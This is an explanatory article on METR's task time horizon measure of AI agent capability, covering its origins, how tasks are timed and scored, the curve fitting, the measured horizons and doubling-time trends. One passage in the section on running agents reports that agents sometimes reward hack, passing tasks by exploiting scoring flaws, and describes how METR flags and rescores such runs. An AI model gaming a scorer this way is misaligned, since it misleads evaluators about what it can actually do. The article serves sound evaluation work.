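# Task time horizons of AI agents as a measure shared by evaluators, forecasters, economists and policymakers

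## What a task time horizon is and why several fields use it

A task time horizon measures an AI agent's capability as a length of human working time. An AI agent here means a language model with software tools that let it read files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its test results imply roughly an even chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published the measure in March 2025. Forecasters of AI progress soon adopted it, as did people who study work or make policy.

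In one of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, the agent receives data in JSON, a common text format, along with example files that show similar data before and after conversion to a different layout. It has to work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, puts the task's human time at 56 minutes. Human time is how long a task takes someone who has the right skills but has never seen the problem before. Elsewhere in METR's collection of tasks, or task suite, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, while rewriting a tool that simulates stock trades so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

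METR has an agent attempt every task in the suite several times and fits a curve that relates the time a task takes a human to the agent's probability of success. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve puts the probability of success at 50%, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which it is 80%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported the 12-hour figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but warned against taking it literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

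### What the number is mistaken for

In November 2026, METR published an extended version of its time horizon graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review said at the time that people had often misinterpreted the original graph.

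A task time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a human, though the name is easily misread as the time an agent can keep working by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its measurements. They take fewer actions, and they often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a 12-hour task, and an agent that ran unattended for a week would not necessarily have a week-long horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand people. An example of what METR means by a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes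 a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

METR also rejects reading the horizon as a share of a job, as if an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do a day's work. METR's baseliners, the people it pays to attempt the tasks, start each one without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would get much more done in eight hours. The tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, whereas the test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. To estimate what share of a job an agent could do, one would need information the horizon doesn't provide: a list of the job's tasks, the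 length of each, and some idea of how well the test carries over to it.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours cannot be trusted even with one-hour tasks. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At that ratio, this agent's 80% horizon would be 20 to 30 minutes, and it would still fail one in five tasks of that length. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

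The word "half" is a little misleading, because an agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which group a particular two-hour task belongs to, which is mostly what someone with that task would want to know.

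### The problem it was meant to solve

AI developers usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A score of 70% means little to anyone who doesn't know the problems, and it can't be compared with 70% on another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved, and that designers often select problems because current models fail them, which skews comparisons with people. They added that models now go from poor to near-perfect scores so quickly that no single benchmark can usefully compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

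By early 2025 the scores had also become hard to reconcile with experience. METR's launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, pointed out that models outdid experts on most exam-style questions yet could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Sorting tasks by how long they take people helped explain this. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR's explanation was that agents had most of the knowledge and skill for single steps but struggled to string many steps together, which an assistant's working day requires far more than a short exam question does.

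People with quite different interests in the unit find it useful. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, rebuild much of METR's calculation but credit the measure with expressing AI capabilities in interpretable units. *BRIDGE* (2026) starts from the same advantage and proposes a way to predict how long humans would take on new benchmarks without timing people on each one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of tasks.

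A time horizon is easy to read, but it can still be wrong, or right only under narrow conditions. Kwa and colleagues caution that a horizon is always relative to a domain, a selection of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people who set the times. A horizon of "two hours" means two hours of those people's time on that kind of task, a qualification that tends to get lost when people cite the number.

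### Earlier versions of the idea

The phrase is older than METR's measure. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report in 2020 on when transformative AI might arrive. In it, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, as reference points. For the estimates that assume a neural network of roughly brain-like size, the formula was:

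$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per "subjective second". For a language model, a subjective second is roughly the time it takes to process the three or four words that a person reads in a second. $P$ is the model's number of adjustable parameters, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how the need for training data grows with $P$. $H$, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience the model needs, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse.

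For predicting the next word, $H$ is tiny, because the model gets the right answer immediately. For running a company, it could be years. Cotra thought $H$ could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The median estimate for training varied by a factor of ten million, from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations, depending on $H$. The length of a job does not determine $H$. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra guessed that the horizon for learning to handle calls would be much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every word.

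Cotra's horizon describes a training problem and is used to estimate a cost, while METR's describes a finished agent and is measured by a test. No formula converts one into the other. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, connects them through a hypothesis about why long tasks are hard for AI. Developers can give a model billions of exercises in predicting the next word, but they can't have it found a company a billion times. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with bringing "time horizons" into common use. That seems right for the phrase, but AI Futures Project attributes the present meaning to a later source, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and the definitions support this.

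Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree instead of a single threshold. Ngo called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would have to found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to one minute and a couple of years away from one hour.

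METR kept Ngo's use of human time as the measure but changed nearly everything else. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts, whereas METR tests mainly software and research tasks and requires the agent only to reach a set standard half the time. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the milestone for their extrapolation partly because Ngo had described a one-month AGI, but they noted that a one-month horizon on software tasks is different and narrower.

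A reader commenting on Ngo's post objected that it matters what the person does during the month, and this objection also applies to METR's measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month, and the reader thought AI might soon be able to do it. Designing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, also takes a month, but most of that time goes into developing new concepts, and the reader expected that language models would never manage it. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but thought it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. METR's measure depends on some version of this assumption, because a single horizon would describe very little if tasks that take humans the same time differed too widely in difficulty for AI.

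### Who uses it, and for what

Evaluators such as METR want to know what a given model can do. They use the horizon as a test result that lets them compare models released years apart on one scale.

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI will reach a given milestone. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, started from METR's trend to estimate when an AI will first code at least as well as the best humans. The estimate also depends on what time horizon an AI would need to code that well, and the AI Futures Project concedes that nobody really knows this.

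Economists want to know what work will change. METR's own answer about jobs gives reasons to doubt that time horizons fit directly into their models, even though many economists already model jobs as bundles of tasks and the measure is in units of task length.

Policymakers, and the people who write safety rules inside AI companies, need to decide when someone must act. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities, and a horizon of a set number of days or weeks is an obvious candidate for a threshold. However, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model, which makes the measure more useful to a forecaster than to a regulator who must rule on a single model.

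Studies of science offer two concepts for groups that share something without agreeing on what it means, and the time horizon plausibly fits both. One is the boundary object, which Star and Griesemer (1989) describe in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of each group, yet robust enough to remain recognisably the same thing for all of them. They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted money. They cooperated through boundary objects, one of which was California itself. The amateur collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same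 outline but showed shaded ecological zones.

A trading zone is the setting in which such cooperation happens. Galison, who discusses trading zones in *Trading Zone* and in a chapter of *Image and Logic* (1997), took the idea from anthropology. Two peoples can agree on rules of exchange while disagreeing completely about what the goods are worth or what the exchange means. Similarly, in the early twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham attributed the electron's mass to its own electromagnetic field and Albert Einstein did not, but all three accepted that laboratory measurements of fast electrons could decide between their theories. At MIT's wartime radar laboratory, theoretical physicists and electrical engineers went further and developed a shared jargon. The physicists learned to replace the full field equations for a piece of microwave equipment with an "equivalent circuit",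 a simple diagram that left out most of the physics and kept the quantities an engineer could calculate with.

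## How evaluators produce the number

METR's success curve reduces about a thousand runs of an AI agent to two numbers, and METR calculates the time horizon from those two with simple arithmetic. Most of the difficult choices come earlier, when METR selects the tasks and works out how long each one would take a person.

### Building tasks that a program can score

Kwa and colleagues built METR's first task suite, TH1, from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 tasks, which METR calls Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these to measure models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, a thirtieth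 of the length of the shortest HCAST task.

Tasks that take under a minute mostly test what a professional programmer knows. A task of about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. A task has to take roughly an hour before it could be a paid project by itself, and eight-hour tasks produce valuable software.

A program scores every attempt. Many tasks are scored pass or fail, and METR converts the scores on the rest to a pass or a fail. For HCAST tasks with a sliding score, the pass mark is the target that METR gave the baseliners. For RE-Bench, METR sets the human time at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the pass mark counts as a failure, the same as an agent that did nothing. This loses information, but it doesn't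 seem to affect the results much. When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with the sliding scores, OpenAI's o3 was still above the long-run trend.

Some tasks are also so similar that an agent that can do one can probably do the others. The roughly 230 tasks in the later suite TH1.1 fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own, rather than 16 times.

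### Timing the baseliners

The human times for TH1 come from more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the average calculated on a logarithmic scale. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits programmers, whose times differ by multiples, because one very slow person has less effect on it. It also matches the success curve, which uses the logarithm of human time.

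METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean. This hardly matters for the SWAA tasks, since 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. But only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on HCAST and RE-Bench, so the mean excludes nearly half of the attempts at those tasks. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded times are probably shorter than a typical baseliner would need.

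*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that taking the failed attempts into account raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. The agents' passes and failures stay the same, but the reanalysis estimates longer times for the tasks they passed than METR had assumed.

When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time that someone took while checking the task for faults. Researchers estimated 21 of the human times in TH1. In TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 29% of the human times are estimates, and estimates are far more common among the long tasks. In its announcement of TH1.1, METR reported measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. TH1 had measured times for six of its 14 tasks of that length.

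If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and half of all attempts failed, as roughly half did on HCAST and RE-Bench, it would need about six people and 240 hours of skilled work to measure how long that one task takes people. That is nearly a tenth of all the human time that went into TH1.

### Running the agent and checking for cheating

A language model can't do these tasks without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model and fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, which don't count towards the result. It then runs the agent on the main suite. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, while METR's later description of the process gives six. A run lasts until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text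 a model reads and writes. About a thousand runs should in theory take a day, but METR typically needs at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or some tasks need repair.

The software used to run the tasks makes some difference to the result. With TH1.1, METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran the old tasks on both systems, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Task-by-task comparisons suggested that o3 and the older GPT-4o did slightly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. On the new tasks the difference nearly disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other. METR concluded that the change of software explains relatively little of the difference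 between its old and new horizons.

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to do the task properly. Cheating on long tasks would distort a horizon the most, because there are so few long tasks that a handful of false passes could move the curve a long way. In TH1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat.

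### Fitting the curve and reading off the horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of passes and failures for each agent. It fits a logistic regression to each agent separately. If $p$ is the agent's probability of success and $t$ is the task's human time in minutes, the success curve is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is positive when success is more likely than failure, zero when they are equally likely, and negative otherwise. The number $\alpha$ is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, since $\log_2 1 = 0$. The number $\beta$ is how far the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon as one of the two fitted numbers, which gives the same result.

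GPT-5's results on TH1 show how this works. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took from METR's report on the model. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the log-odds at 25 minutes are $\ln 4$, or 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes $\log_2(137/25)$, or 2.45, doublings. This gives:

$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{2.45} \approx 0.565 \qquad \alpha = 0.565 \times \log_2 137 \approx 4.01$$

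An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log-odds there are $-0.565 \times 1.81$, or about $-1.02$, and the probability of success is about 26%. The same calculation gives 66% for a one-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour task. Each doubling of the human time multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, wherever on the curve one starts. (This constancy is an assumption of the formula, and Nguyen and Fithian relax it in their reanalysis.)

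The curve declines slowly, so an agent should complete some tasks much longer than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues saw this with o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes but succeeded on several tasks of more than four hours. People who cite the horizon sometimes miss this. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a web page where the research group Epoch AI republishes METR's results, summarizes a model's score as the longest task it can complete, although the page's fuller description of the method is correct.

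The formula also explains why the 80% horizon is so much shorter. It lies $1.386/\beta$ doublings below the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.54 and 0.69. For a 99% chance of success, GPT-5's curve gives a human time of only 29 seconds. This estimate deserves little weight because it falls among the SWAA tasks, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where those give way to HCAST tasks.

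Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR (2026) points out the odd result that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks. More successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, which can lower the predicted success rate on short tasks. Suppose a successor to GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of four hours but a $\beta$ of 0.4. Its predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 40% instead of GPT-5's 26%, yet its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes instead of GPT-5's 25. METR thinks a more flexible curve would be better but hasn't adopted one, partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand and partly because the 80% horizon started as something of an afterthought.

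The last step is to estimate how uncertain the horizon is. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks from those families, then runs from those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. Any family, task or run can be drawn more than once or not at all. METR repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The interval shows roughly how much the horizon could have changed if METR had built a different set of similar tasks. Errors from the choice of tasks affect all agents together, because a suite with unusually easy two-hour tasks would raise the measured horizon of every agent that could attempt them. This is the main reason Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

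The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, although they aren't. ErnestScribbler found that including their uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. This modest increase assumes that the errors on different tasks are mostly unrelated. If METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than the people of interest, by about as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

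### Which people the hours belong to

METR has some evidence on how much it matters whom evaluators time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix a small set of real problems in it. AI agents did worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times, but about as well as one would predict from the contractors'.

If that gap held generally, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who already knew the project. The experiment was small and covered one organisation's code, so the exact range probably doesn't apply elsewhere. Still, the gap is larger than the uncertainty from any of the statistical choices above, and it is probably the most important correction for an employer comparing an agent with an established employee.

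Correcting for context changes the estimate in the opposite direction from correcting for failed attempts, but the two don't cancel out. Counting failed attempts gives a better estimate of how long METR's contractors need, while allowing for context gives an estimate for a different group of people.

The choice of people whose times measure the tasks can also affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real repairs to open-source software. Its human times are estimates of how long an engineer would take after spending a few hours with the code. Time horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too short compared with contractors' times, especially for the easiest tasks. Such an error would shrink the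 horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, making progress look faster than it was.

### The measured horizons

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for selected models in order of release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The GPT-2 figure is from Kwa and colleagues, and the other figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's announcement of TH1.1.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
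| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | not tested |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes (44–144) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
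| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not listed | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | not listed | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

A model can have several published horizons. METR has reported 110, 94 and 121 minutes for o3 at different times, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than an hour when METR changed the task suite. Most of these changes are within the confidence intervals, but anyone comparing two models should still check that both figures come from the same suite.

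TH1.1 has 73 tasks that weren't in TH1, all from HCAST. METR had held them back from TH1 and added them once they had passed its quality checks. The added long tasks made the horizon estimates for the best models less uncertain. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times the estimate on TH1.1. Uncertainty rose again as agents improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was more than five times the estimate.

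On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its curves. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fitted slope from becoming too steep when there are few data points. It has little effect on the estimate for an agent that passes about half of the suite. But if an agent passes nearly every task, its success rate would fall to 50% only among the longest tasks or beyond them, and a slightly flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The setting was therefore harmless in 2025 but could shift the estimated time horizons of the best models in 2026. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table is Cotra's figure, from two days after the correction.

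METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. The model's reported time horizon of "at least 16 hours" reflects this limit. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so it doesn't rule out a time horizon shorter than the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR can only locate the point where an agent fails half the time if the agent fails a good number of tasks. TH1.1 had few such tasks left, and METR had to estimate how long most of them take humans.

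METR's list also has gaps. In the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it only publishes figures it is confident in, and a model may be missing simply because METR lacked the staff time to test it.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon always takes the same time to double. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

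The horizons of recent models already seemed to be doubling faster than every seven months. o3's horizon was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, and the models from 2024 gave a shorter doubling time of 143 days. But Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in a separate recent trend because they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

TH1.1 strengthened the case that time horizons have been growing faster in recent years. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on TH1.1, compared with 165 on TH1. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Over the whole period since 2019, it was 196 days on both suites, but this agreement means less than it seems to because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

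The difference between 165 and 131 days comes from the new task suite rather than new progress, because METR was mostly testing the same models again. The new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule. It considers the new suite better overall, and that may be right. But a reader who saw "seven months" in 2025 and "four months" in 2026 would naturally conclude that AI progress had sped up by that much, when part of the change came from the period measured and part from the tasks.

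Press reports have added to this confusion. Newsroom America and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) both describe METR's original graph as showing a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues combined TH1.1 with a new suite, TH2, and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The January figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is well inside this interval, so the new estimate doesn't show that the trend accelerated during 2026. But it makes a return to the original doubling time of seven months look unlikely on tasks of this kind. The interval is wide in practical terms. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months, between fivefold and sixfold at 4.9 months, and more than fiftyfold at 2.1 months. At seven months, it would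 slightly more than triple.

### TH2 and the problem of timing week-long tasks

METR had been planning longer tasks for most of the year. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, which was no longer long enough for agents that could complete most of them. TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. This let METR report horizons beyond the 16-hour limit. According to Faisal, citing The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though models still fell short of people in METR's separate tests of judgment.

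TH2 has enough tasks that the best agents fail, but it worsens the shortage of measured human times. METR has timed people on few of its long tasks and relies on estimates for the others. The people estimating the time for a task of 40 hours or more may never have watched anyone complete it. A one-week horizon is therefore a claim about how agents perform on tasks that experts think would take a week, which is weaker than the claim METR could make about a 30-minute horizon.

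How much errors in the human time estimates affect the doubling time depends on the kind of error. If every human time in METR's suites were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. This is why the doubling time has changed little in most checks of the trend. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it moved by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons by nearly half.

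An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured doubling time. GPT-5's 214 minutes is about three and a half doublings short of a 40-hour week. If experts overestimated week-long tasks by a factor of two while METR had the shorter tasks right, one of those doublings would be an artefact, and the true doubling time over that stretch would be about 40% longer than the measured one. The error could equally run the other way. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger baseliners attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average baseliner and make progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on which baseliner attempted which task, which would be needed to test this.

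## Whether human time measures what is hard for AI

METR fits its success curve on the assumption that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI agents by the same amount, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Timing the baseliners better would not test this assumption, because accurate times could still be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Anyone who compares two horizons, extends the trend or applies it to other kinds of work relies on the assumption to some degree.

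### Item-response theory and the straight line

Educational testers have long dealt with a similar problem, since a student's exam score depends on both the student and the questions on the exam. Item-response theory is a family of statistical methods for separating the two. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer depend only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The estimates have no natural unit, so an ability of 1.3 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale.

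If agents are the students and tasks are the questions, METR's method is item-response theory with a shortcut. Instead of estimating a task's difficulty from the results, METR takes it to be the logarithm of the human time. This is what allows METR to state ability in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested the shortcut on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, using the results of 26 models. They let the data determine how human time converts into difficulty:

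$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the probability that agent $j$ completes a task with human time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is the same for every agent. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's curve is the case where $f$ is a straight line and each agent has its own $\beta$. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each agent, and they predicted no better than the straight line. A shared spline is fitted to the results of all 26 models, which is probably why it did better.

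The shared spline is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. An agent therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

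METR's graph looks like a good record of relative ability, even for the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the best horizons passed through this range. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's published horizons with the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their own model. After rescaling, the two matched almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than METR's horizons matched the recalculated ones. An agent's ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch is too short to change that ability much. But the graph's labels in minutes appear to be wrong in places, and the recalculated horizons for some of the GPT-4-era models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

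The flat stretch could also reflect METR's task suite rather than AI. In a research note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) points out that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types of task that are common at a given length matter a lot. If many of METR's five-minute tasks were unusually hard for AI, or many of its 20-minute tasks unusually easy, the spline would flatten between those lengths. Testing this would require a new set of tasks of those lengths.

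### How well the new curve predicts

A flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested it on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group with models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) and two scores that measure how well a model places the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score with three different task weightings, which gave 12 comparisons.

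The shared spline by itself and a fuller model that gives each task its own difficulty both did better than a straight line on all 12 comparisons. That line had the same slope for all agents and had itself done better than METR's original method on 11 of the 12.

The 12 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they all reuse the same predictions. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis mainly corrects the estimates for older models and would hardly change the one for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

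Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth in horizons. Their models don't use release dates, which appear only in plots of the results. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability is enough to describe each agent, and that the human times are sound.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for current models. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement would carry an agent from a one-day to a one-week horizon, and METR's straight-line fit would not show that anything unusual had happened. If week-long tasks were disproportionately hard, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept rising. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 depends partly on tasks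 in this less familiar range.

ErnestScribbler's robustness check varied the human times and found stable doubling times. That doesn't remove this worry, because a doubling time can stay stable despite errors in the human times and still depend on how human time relates to difficulty.

### Tasks of the same length

GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many two-hour tasks are typical of agents. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if the straight-line model were right and the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so tasks of the same length evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are for AI.

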